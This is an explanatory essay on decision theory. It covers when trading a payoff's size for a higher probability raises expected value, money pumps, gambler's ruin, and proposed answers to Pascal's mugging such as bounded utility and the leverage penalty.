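# Trading payoff size for probability: when it raises expected value and when it can be exploited

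## What are expected value and utility, and what does it mean to trade payoff for probability?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person or any other decision-maker) should choose when it is unsure what will result. The standard rule is to multiply how good each possible result of an option would be by how likely it is, add these up, and choose the option with the highest total. An agent that follows this rule will sometimes accept a smaller reward for better odds of getting it, or worse odds for a bigger reward.

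Either trade is ordinary on its own. Someone who sells a lottery ticket for cash gives up payoff size for better odds, and the buyer does the reverse. Problems arise when an agent makes a long series of these trades, because it can accept each one as an improvement and end up with a gamble very different from the one it started with. Whether the agent is then better off depends on what makes one gamble worth more than another.

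### Expected payoff and expected value

A payoff is what a gamble delivers if it succeeds, in raw units such as dollars, years of life or lives saved. A prospect is a payoff together with its probability. Decision theorists also use "prospect" for gambles with many possible prizes, but one prize is enough to show how trading payoff for probability works. Failure therefore delivers nothing unless stated otherwise.

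A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected payoff is the probability of heads times the payoff, ½ × $100 = $50. The average payoff over a great many tickets would be very close to $50, though no single ticket pays that amount.

Early writers on probability treated that average as the worth of the gamble. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli disagreed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. The odds are the same for both men, but the money would do them different amounts of good, and Bernoulli proposed measuring that good instead of the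 money.

Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent, with getting nothing set at zero. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, the ticket is worth about 1,320 ducats to a man who owns 100, so he gains a lot by selling it for 9,000. It is worth about 9,540 to a man who owns 100,000, so he gains a little by buying it at that price.

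Bernoulli quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested a simpler formula, where the worth of money might grow with its square root, so 40 million ducats would give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. The square root function is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it wins, the $100 payoff has a utility of 10.

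Expected value is probability times utility, so the coin-toss ticket has an expected value of ½ × 10 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5. This agent should therefore sell the ticket for anything above $25, although the expected payoff is $50. (Many decision theorists call this quantity expected utility, and some keep "expected value" for a sum over how good outcomes are in themselves, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.)

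The two measures can also rank a pair of prospects in opposite orders:

| | Long shot | Better odds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $10,000 | $1,600 |
| Probability | 10% | 50% |
| Expected payoff | $1,000 | $800 |
| Utility (square root of dollars) | 100 | 40 |
| Expected value | 10 | 20 |

An agent that cares only about the average number of dollars keeps the long shot. An agent with square-root utility swaps it for the better odds, which doubles its expected value but gives up $200 of expected payoff. Neither choice is a mistake. Ranking options by expected payoff and by expected value is certain to give the same order only if utility is proportional to payoff, so that twice the money is twice as good. Bernoulli pointed out that this is nearly true when the sums at stake are tiny compared with the agent's wealth, which is why maximizing expected payoff works fairly well for small bets.

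It fails badly for large ones, and both men considered the same extreme case. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each throw adds half a ducat to the expected payoff, and the number of throws has no limit, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet Cramer wrote that no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. The game is worth about six ducats to someone who owns a thousand by Bernoulli's formula, and less than three by Cramer's square root. Cramer also tried a cruder fix, counting every sum above about 16.8 million ducats as no better than that sum. This is an early example of bounded utility, a utility function with a ceiling.

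### Why this is the standard rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", which concerns choosing suitable means to one's ends. The justification for the theory is not obvious, because the long-run average is a good reason to care about expected payoff when a bet is repeated many times, but a much weaker one when the bet is made only once.

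The usual defence starts from preferences instead of averages. It goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and in its modern form it rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
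- Continuity: if one prospect lies between a worse and a better one in the agent's ranking, some gamble between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The agent doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, its utilities can be inferred from its choices.

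This can look circular, and von Neumann and Morgenstern came close to admitting it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* separates the steps of the argument, which makes it easier to see where someone might disagree. One premise is that rational preferences obey the axioms, another is the theorem itself, and a further one is that the function the theorem supplies is the agent's true utility function. A person could accept all the mathematics and still doubt that last premise.

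Most of the disagreement has been over the axioms, especially independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the 1950s. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. Removing the shared 66% chance of $2,400 from the first pair leaves the second pair, so the first choice implies that 34% of the utility of $2,400 exceeds 33% of the utility of $2,500, and the second choice implies the opposite. Some philosophers conclude that such people are making a mistake, and others that independence is too strict a requirement. An agent that does maximise expected value has to apply the same ratio between the two utilities in both choices.

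### Utility has no natural unit or zero

The theorem allows more than one set of utility numbers for the same preferences. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have ¾. But utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would represent the same preferences, because Bangkok's utility is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

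Schwarz compares utility with temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only in Celsius. Similarly, saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is meaningless until we choose a zero point. Comparisons between differences in utility still hold when the scale changes.

For a gamble with one prize and one blank, the gap that matters is the gap between the prize and getting nothing. Write u(x) for the utility of a payoff x and p for its probability. The expected value is then

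p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(nothing) = u(nothing) + p × [u(x) − u(nothing)].

The expected utility of every prospect of this kind includes the same starting value, u(nothing), which cancels when prospects are compared. The comparison then depends only on each prospect's probability and on how much the utility of its payoff exceeds u(nothing). Changing the unit of utility multiplies all these differences by the same factor, and changing the zero point doesn't affect them, so the ratio between any two differences stays the same. We can set u(nothing) to zero for convenience, since the ratio of the differences is then the ratio of the utilities themselves.

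Leaving out the utility of winning nothing can give the wrong answer. If we subtract 30 from every utility in the table above, the $10,000 has a utility of 70, the $1,600 has 10, and winning nothing has −30. Multiplying only the prizes' utilities by their probabilities gives 7 for the long shot and 5 for the better odds, which wrongly favors the long shot. Including the chance of winning nothing changes the totals to −20 and −10, so the better odds are ahead by 10, as they were before the subtraction.

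Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a way to measure such a ratio directly. An agent chooses between one unit of some good for certain and a chance of two units, with nothing otherwise. The chance that makes the agent indifferent equals the utility of one unit divided by the utility of two. For example, an agent with square-root utility is indifferent between a sure $100 and about a 71% chance of $200. If its utility were proportional to money, that chance would be 50%.

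### Trades in two directions

A trade towards probability means giving up a prospect for one with a smaller payoff and a higher probability, such as swapping a 10% chance of $10,000 for a 50% chance of $1,600.

A trade towards size exchanges a prospect for one with a larger payoff but a lower probability. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save one life and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Switching from the first charity to the second raises the expected number of lives saved from 1 to 10.

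If utility is proportional to lives saved, that move also multiplies expected value by ten. If utility were the square root of lives saved, the risky charity would have an expected value of about 0.32, compared with 1 for the safe one, and the donor should stay with the safe one. So the direction of a trade does not determine whether it is good. Philosophers have mostly worried about trades towards size. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, frames the question as how much an agent should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. Trades towards probability look much safer and have received less attention.

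### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to the starting point with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. But the academic also prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, because in each case the added prestige outweighs a slightly lower salary. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. The academic starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for each switch, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full one. After three switches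 the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

An academic who knew the dean's whole plan could avoid the fee in this version. They would see that accepting the associate post leads to paying for the original contract, so they would stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson grants this and reorders the offers. Now the dean first asks for a small fee to let the academic keep the full professorship permanently. The dean offers the associate post to anyone who refuses, and the assistant post to anyone who refuses that too. An academic who looks ahead knows that they would take the assistant post at the last step, so they would take the associate post at the step before to avoid it. Their first choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee, and they pay the fee. If they had been able to turn down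 all three offers, they would have kept the full professorship without paying.

No finite series of trades can money-pump an agent that ranks prospects by expected value and keeps its utilities fixed. The agent pays for a switch only if the switch raises its expected value, so it cannot end up back at its original prospect with less money. Infinite series of offers are a harder case, though Gustafsson argues that foresight protects the agent there too. A series of trades that give up payoff for probability is not a money pump in this sense anyway, because the agent ends with a different prospect from the one it started with. Such a series can still ruin the agent, but only if its utilities are wrong or change between offers.

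## When does a smaller, likelier payoff have the higher expected value?

Suppose an agent holds a prospect with payoff x and probability p, and someone offers to replace it with a smaller payoff x′ at a higher probability p′. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the old prospect has an expected value of p × u(x) and the new one has p′ × u(x′). The trade raises expected value exactly when

p′ × u(x′) > p × u(x).

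Dividing both sides by p and by u(x′), which are both positive, puts the probabilities on one side and the utilities on the other:

p′/p > u(x)/u(x′).

The left side is the factor by which the probability grows, and the right side is the factor by which the utility shrinks. The agent should accept if the left side is larger, refuse if the right side is larger, and be indifferent if they are equal.

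Because the test compares ratios, the number of percentage points gained is a poor guide to how much of the payoff is worth giving up. Going from a 0.1% chance to a 0.3% chance adds only 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the probability, so it is worth giving up less than two thirds of the payoff's utility. Going from 50% to 60% adds ten points, but it is worth giving up less than a sixth of the payoff's utility.

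### A series of trades towards probability

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test applies to a series of offers. An agent's utility equals the number of dollars it wins. It starts with a 0.1% chance of $1,000,000, and someone then makes it five offers.

| Prospect | Expected value | Probability grows by a factor of | Payoff shrinks by a factor of | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
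| $1,000,000 at 0.1% | $1,000 | | | (start) |
| $400,000 at 0.3% | $1,200 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| $100,000 at 1.5% | $1,500 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| $20,000 at 9% | $1,800 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| $4,000 at 50% | $2,000 | 5.6 | 5 | Yes |
| $1,900 for certain | $1,900 | 2 | 2.1 | No |

After four trades, the payoff has fallen 250-fold, from $1,000,000 to $4,000, but its probability has risen 500-fold, so the expected value has doubled. The chance of ending up with nothing has dropped from 99.9% to 50%.

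The agent refuses the last offer even though it involves a proportionally much smaller cut in payoff than the earlier trades did. Those trades cut the payoff to between two fifths and a fifth of its previous size, but the agent accepted them because the probability was low enough to grow by an even larger factor. A 50% probability can at most double, so a sure payoff would have to exceed $2,000 to be worth taking, and the offer is only $1,900. In general, an agent with a probability p of success should never accept a payoff with less than p times the utility of its current one, because even certainty would not make up for the loss.

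The answer would be different for an agent with square-root utility. Going from $4,000 to $1,900 reduces that agent's utility by a factor of only 1.45, so doubling the probability more than makes up for the loss, and the agent should take the sure $1,900.

If every trade in a series passes the test, a single trade from start to finish passes too, so splitting a bad trade into small steps does not help it pass. The probability factors of the four accepted trades multiply to 500, and their payoff factors multiply to 250. Those are also the factors for a single trade from the first prospect straight to the fifth, which would therefore pass. The same multiplication works for any series, so if the whole trade would lower expected value, at least one step must fail, and the agent will stop there.

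A direct trade can pass even when the last step of the series fails. Trading the 0.1% chance of $1,000,000 for a sure $1,900 passes because the original prospect has an expected value of only $1,000. The last step fails because the prospect the agent holds by then is worth more than $1,900 in expectation.

So the order of the offers can matter. An agent offered $1,900 first would take it, and might then never hear about the 50% chance of $4,000. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the term "myopic choice" for assessing each choice as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. A myopic agent can miss the best prospect, but it still ends up with something better than it started with.

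### How far such a series can go

Because no probability exceeds 1, there is a limit to how far a series of trades of payoff size for higher probability can reduce the agent's payoff, and to how much it can raise expected value.

Call the starting payoff and probability x₀ and p₀, and call the ones after n accepted trades xₙ and pₙ. Each accepted trade raised expected value, so

pₙ × u(xₙ) > p₀ × u(x₀).

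For the floor, note that pₙ is at most 1, so u(xₙ) is at least as large as pₙ × u(xₙ). It follows that

u(xₙ) > p₀ × u(x₀).

The utility of the final payoff is therefore always greater than the agent's initial expected value. In the dollar example, no series of acceptable trades can reduce the payoff to $1,000 or less. This minimum also rises as the agent trades. Once the agent holds a prospect with an expected value of $2,000, no later trade towards probability can reduce its payoff below $2,000.

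The ceiling needs one more fact, which is that every trade towards probability reduces the payoff. If a smaller payoff always has less utility, then

pₙ × u(xₙ) ≤ u(xₙ) < u(x₀).

Dividing by the starting expected value, p₀ × u(x₀), shows that the series multiplies expected value by less than 1/p₀. An agent that starts with a 0.1% chance can raise its expected value by a factor of almost 1,000 at best, and only if it is offered a nearly certain payoff of almost $1,000,000. An agent that starts with a 50% chance can't quite double its expected value.

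Neither limit caps the number of trades, since each trade could raise the probability by a tiny amount. But if each trade at least doubles the probability, a series that starts at 0.1% can have at most nine trades, because a tenth would take the probability above 100%. Trades for a larger, less likely payoff can continue forever, since a probability can keep halving without reaching zero.

The floor is on utility, so its dollar equivalent depends on the agent. For an agent with square-root utility, a 0.1% chance of $1,000,000 has an expected utility of 1, the same as a sure dollar. This agent could correctly trade all the way down to a sure payoff of just over one dollar. The original prospect has an expected payoff of $1,000, but if the utilities are right, it was worth only one dollar to this agent.

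Charging for the trades can't push the agent's expected value below its starting level either. An agent whose utility is equal to dollars would pay up to $200 for the first trade in the table, then up to $300, $300 and $200, or $1,000 in all. If it pays nearly that much, the seller gets almost the entire gain, and half the time the agent ends up about $1,000 poorer with no prize. But its expected value after fees is still slightly above the $1,000 it began with.

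So the series never lowers the expected value of an agent whose utilities are right, though the agent may still be unlucky. The proof also relies on the utilities staying the same from one trade to the next. When the agent accepts a 0.3% chance of $400,000, it compares the utility of $400,000 with that of $1,000,000, and it has to use the same utility for $400,000 when it gives up that prospect for the next one. If that utility changes in between, both trades can pass the test and still be a loss when taken together. The probabilities have to be right as well, and sometimes the size of a promised payoff is a reason to doubt that it will arrive.

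These limits apply after any finite number of trades. An endless series is different because the agent might never stop to collect anything. Gustafsson discusses an extreme case in *Money-Pump Arguments*, in which someone keeps offering an agent more money. The agent can leave with what it has by turning down an offer, but if it accepts every offer forever, it must return all the money and pay a penalty. Each acceptance looks like an improvement, so it may seem that a rational agent has to accept them all and lose.

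Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. An agent that looked ahead would know this and see that accepting the first offer leads to the penalty. Accepting the first offer would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. This shows only that rationality can't require accepting every offer. Gustafsson needs a stronger principle about looking ahead to show that rationality doesn't permit it either.

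### What changes when the agent gambles repeatedly

In the series above, the agent swaps one prospect for another before any is settled, and it plays only the last one. Investors and gamblers, however, usually play many gambles one after another.

For someone who can afford to keep playing, repetition makes the average payoff more reliable. A thousand independent copies of the first prospect in the table have a total expected payoff of $1,000,000, but there is a 37% chance that none of them pays. A thousand independent copies of the fifth prospect have a total expected payoff of $2,000,000, and the total will be between about $1.88 million and $2.12 million 95% of the time.

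Some philosophers use this effect to argue against theories that allow risk aversion. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* examines the argument that, because each decision is one in a very long sequence, the law of large numbers means these theories lead to the same choices as risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases. If that is right, allowing risk aversion complicates a theory but changes very little in practice.

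But an agent with limited funds can go broke before its average result per bet gets close to the expected value. In the classic model, the gambler's ruin, a gambler starts with n units of money and bets one unit at a time at even money, winning each bet with probability p. The gambler stops on reaching T units or running out of money.

Let P(n) be the chance of reaching the target from n units. After one bet the gambler has either n + 1 or n − 1 units, so

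P(n) = p × P(n + 1) + (1 − p) × P(n − 1).

We also know that P(0) = 0 and P(T) = 1. If p isn't exactly one half, the solution is

P(n) = (1 − zⁿ) / (1 − zᵀ), where z = (1 − p)/p.

For example, a gambler with 100 units who wins 50.5% of the time makes an average profit of 1% of the stake on each bet. The chance of tripling the money before losing it all is about 87%. Raising the target makes little difference, since the chance of ruin is only about 13.5% even with no upper limit. *Gambler's ruin probability* (2012) gives the general rule that a gambler with no target is certain to be ruined whenever the average profit is zero or negative, even if the wins and losses come in different sizes.

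*Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) analyses bets in which a win pays more than the stake. Venture capital roughly fits this pattern, with many small losses and a few very large successes. In Whelan's model, a win brings a profit of K units and a loss costs one unit. As K rises, the probability of winning falls so that the average profit per bet stays the same. Raising K therefore trades probability for payoff size, and lowering it does the reverse.

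The table shows results for a gambler who starts with 100 units, stakes one unit per bet and tries to triple the money. The figures for an average loss of 1% come from an earlier version of the paper, *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs* (2025). Final wealth is the average final amount as a multiple of starting wealth.

| Profit from a win | Chance of winning a bet | Ruin, with 1% average profit | Final wealth, with 1% average profit | Ruin, with 1% average loss | Final wealth, with 1% average loss |
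|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | about 50% | 13% | 2.6 | 98% | 0.05 |
| 2 units | about 33% | 34% | 2.0 | 91% | 0.27 |
| 20 units | about 5% | 64% | 1.1 | 71% | 0.90 |

When the average profit is positive, rarer and larger wins make ruin much more likely. With twenty-unit wins, the gambler's chance of ruin is 64%, close to the roughly 67% it would be with no edge.

Whelan attributes this to variance, which measures how widely results spread around their average. Over 1,000 bets, the 1% edge adds an average of ten units with either bet. If nothing stopped the gambler early, the standard deviation of the total would be about 32 units with even-money bets and about 142 with twenty-unit wins. The second figure exceeds the gambler's starting wealth, so an ordinary run of bad luck is enough to end the game.

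Ruin also explains why average final wealth can differ so much when the average profit per bet is identical. Total expected profit is the average profit per bet multiplied by the expected number of bets. At 0.01 units per bet, the final wealth figures in the table imply that the even-money game lasts about 16,000 bets on average, and the game with twenty-unit wins only about 1,100. Gamblers who go broke or reach the target early both miss the expected profit from further bets, but those who reach the target finish with the target amount instead of nothing.

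With an average loss of 1%, the pattern reverses. The gambler does best not to play at all. In a long game the losses accumulate, and a rare big win offers a chance to reach the target before they do. Switching to a smaller, likelier payoff with the same average loss would raise the chance of ruin from 71% to 98%.

The gambler can also reduce the danger by betting less. For even-money bets with a 1% edge, the formula above gives a chance of ruin of about 34% if the stake is 2% of starting wealth, and about 2% if the stake is 0.5%. The Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for sizing bets, sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. In this model, the Kelly stake as a share of current wealth is the average profit divided by K. That is 1% for even-money bets, 0.5% when a win pays two units and 0.05% when it pays twenty. Whelan's gambler starts out staking twenty times the Kelly stake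 on bets that pay twenty units.

The ratio test still holds, but these results affect which utilities belong in it. The three profitable bets look equally good when each bet is judged alone, with utility equal to units won, but they lead to very different average final wealth because money in hand also lets the gambler keep playing. In the profitable even-money game, a gambler down to one unit has about a 2% chance of reaching 300, so that last unit adds about six units to expected final wealth. For a gambler who already has 100 units, one more adds only about 0.8. An agent that cares about its final wealth should use these values in the test instead of the number of units won.

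## What if the odds depend on how much is promised?

So far, the payoff of each offer hasn't affected its probability, but with promises, the odds depend on the amount. If a stranger promises to pay $100 tomorrow, an agent might give that a 1% chance. It would probably trust a promise of $1,000,000 less and a promise of $20 more, so whoever chooses the size of the promise also changes its odds.

A power law is a simple model of this. Suppose the agent's probability that a promise of x will come true is

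p(x) = c × x⁻ᵃ,

where a measures how quickly belief falls as the promise grows and c sets the overall level of trust. If utility is proportional to payoff, the promise has an expected value of

p(x) × x = c × x¹⁻ᵃ.

Cutting the promise by a factor of k multiplies its probability by kᵃ. By the ratio test, this raises expected value exactly when kᵃ is larger than k, that is, when a is above 1. If a is below 1, the agent gains by trading towards size instead. If a equals 1, the size of the promise does not affect expected value. The table starts each schedule from the same $100 promise.

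| Promise | Steep fall (a = 2) | Proportional fall (a = 1) | Slow fall (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25%, worth $5 | 5%, worth $1 | 2.2%, worth $0.45 |
| $100 | 1%, worth $1 | 1%, worth $1 | 1%, worth $1 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion, worth $0.0001 | 1 in a million, worth $1 | 1 in 10,000, worth $100 |

The formula fails for very small promises, where it would give a probability above 1. With a = 2, belief reaches 100% at $10, and anything smaller is worth only its face value, so $10 is the most valuable promise to this agent. With a = 0.5, a larger promise is always worth more, so there is no maximum.

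The dividing line is at a = 1 only because utility is proportional to payoff. For an agent with square-root utility it is at a = ½, and for an agent with bounded utility any positive a makes very large promises nearly worthless. Real beliefs needn't follow one power law at every size. With proportional utility, doubling a promise of any size lowers its expected utility if it more than halves the agent's belief that the promise will be kept.

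### Pascal's mugging

The best-known puzzle about belief that falls too slowly as the promised payoff grows is Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The victim trades something small and certain for a tiny chance of something enormous. Bostrom (2009) retells it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which would be worth 20 livres at those odds. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts the man has that much money and finds the larger promise much less believable. His refusal is sensible, and he only has to put the chance below 1 in 2,000 to justify it.

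The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's utility is proportional to days of happy life, with no ceiling. He gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep a promise of any size. They agree that the 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day, so Pascal would break even if promised 10 quadrillion extra days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 days and lose one.

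Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give a single probability before he heard the promise. That amounts to setting a = 0, so expected value grows in proportion to the amount the mugger promises. The philosopher Peter Baumann objected that the probability should fall as the promise grows. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) rejects this answer because the mugger would use the same magic for any amount. A commenter there replies that someone might give a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, but if he then promises an easy card trick, the chance that he'll perform it is more like 80%.

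The card trick shows that belief should depend on the size of the promise, but not how far it should fall as the promise grows. Suppose the mugger can deliver up to some limit that Pascal doesn't know. Pascal's belief in a promise of x can't exceed his probability that the limit is at least x. If he is sure that some finite limit exists, this probability must shrink towards zero as x grows. But if he gives even a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance to an honest mugger with no limit, his belief can never fall below that, and a large enough promise will always make the deal worth taking in expectation.

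The writer Gwern argues in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that such a minimum is impossible, because adding it up over infinitely many possible offers would give infinity. This argument fails because each probability is conditional on the mugger having made a different offer, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. For example, a scrupulous banker might be 99% likely to honour any cheque he writes, whatever the amount.

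Even without a minimum, Pascal's belief might fall too slowly as the promise grows. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the mugger's limit is at least x can't exceed the average limit Pascal expects, divided by x. If that average is finite, no promise can be worth more to Pascal than the average. But some respectable ways of assigning probabilities make the average infinite.

### Huge payoffs with short descriptions

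Yudkowsky's original mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim refuses. The arrows stand for repeated operations. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but a very short computer program can define it.

That matters because of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. It halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so twenty extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million. Yudkowsky still worried that an AI built on this principle would let tiny chances of 3^^^^3 deaths override all its other goals.

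In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky shows where the penalty stops working. If the mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, a 332-bit description makes his claim improbable enough to cancel the payoff, and a full account of his magic might well be that long. If he offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), the description would need to be roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits long. But naming the larger number takes hardly any more bits than naming the smaller one, so the probability barely falls while the payoff grows enormously.

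By this standard, Bostrom's figures are too small to cause trouble, and Yudkowsky would readily put the chance that a stranger has magic powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. But Bostrom's mugger could then name a larger number.

The problem can arise even when nobody makes a threat. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence a positive probability, no smaller than a minimum set by some computable function. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, some hypotheses have payoffs that grow like the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the largest outputs of programs up to a given size and eventually outgrow any computable function. Infinitely many hypotheses then have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value, so the expected value sum doesn't converge.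 For this agent, a computable utility function gives well-defined expected values if and only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares only about what it perceives. Possible ways around this include caring about things other than perceptions, considering fewer hypotheses and using an uncomputable utility function, but de Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be simplest. According to LessWrong's summary of the debate, these proofs should not be taken to show that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank such gambles without giving them numerical expected values.

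### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall in proportion to the size of the promise. If N people exist and one person can decide the fate of all of them, very few of the N can be in that position. Someone who knows nothing else about their place in the world should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N of being that person. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. For promises about numbers of lives, it gives a = 1, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the number.

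The argument depends on counting people, so it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens to make a single person suffer with an intensity of 3^^^3, as a comment in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out. It also doesn't clearly help Bostrom's Pascal, whose reward is extra life for himself. A broader version might count moments of life instead of people, since only one of those 1,000 quadrillion days would be the day Pascal met the mugger.

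The penalty also relies on a disputed assumption about how to reason from one's own existence. *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* argues that the penalty follows if people treat themselves as random members of a suitable group of observers. Under a rival assumption, they instead compare the expected number of people who meet honest muggers with the expected number who meet any mugger, which gives no well-defined probability if the expected population is infinite. The essay argues that the rival assumption fits better with utility proportional to the number of lives, the kind of utility that makes the mugging a problem.

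Gwern's objection that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary large problems is weak, because ordinary evidence can overcome the low starting odds. Gwern's example is global warming. Billions or trillions of future people will live with its effects, so we would have to start by giving humanity a one in billions or trillions chance of being able to do anything about it. But Yudkowsky estimates that the penalty gives the hundred billion humans who have ever lived a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being responsible, as a group, for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. Overcoming even that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room supplies far more.

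Gathering enough evidence to overcome the penalty is much harder when the number is a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who tears open the sky to show a sceptic the controls of the simulation. The sceptic still refuses to pay, because their starting probability was one in a googolplex and no human could take in the 10¹⁰⁰ or so bits of evidence needed to overcome it. The same person later rejects a colleague's simple physical theory that fits all the telescope data, because it implies that our descendants could number a googolplex. A strict enough penalty protects someone from the mugger but also prevents them from learning certain truths about the universe.

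Updating on the evidence partly answers this worry. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability that he is truthful then rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved. The sceptic should pay the five dollars while still believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying. The amount they should pay then depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger names.

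Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever. If he saw the torn sky, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny probability, even though that breaks the usual rules for updating beliefs. He still saw no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty. Both are needed because, under the leverage penalty alone, each possible number of lives adds one expected life to the total, so the sum over N lives, N + 1 lives and so on is still infinite.

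### A limit on probability times utility

Another proposal, from a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, is an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" that directly requires probability times utility to stay below some bound for all events, given what the agent currently knows. This rules out a = 0.5 and allows a = 1.

Other commenters find two gaps in the rule. First, if the bound is worth 20 happy years, a mugger can still take almost everything the agent has. Second, the bound may depend on what the agent knows, which the mugger changes by speaking. Each larger number he names could raise the bound, so he could still make the expected value as high as he liked.

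The obvious repair is to use one bound, B, for every possible state of knowledge. But then no evidence can lead the agent to give a payoff of utility U a probability above B/U, which is a harsher version of the sceptic's problem. The rule describes what a safe agent's beliefs would look like, but gives no reason to think those beliefs are true.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek would allow agents to ignore outlandish outcomes without changing their probabilities. An outcome is outlandish if it is possible only when theories the agent hardly believes turn out to be true. Kaczmarek contrasts the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both payoffs are very unlikely, but snow fits our best understanding of the world and the mugger's interdimensional magic doesn't, so an agent can take the warlord's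 gamble and refuse the mugger's.

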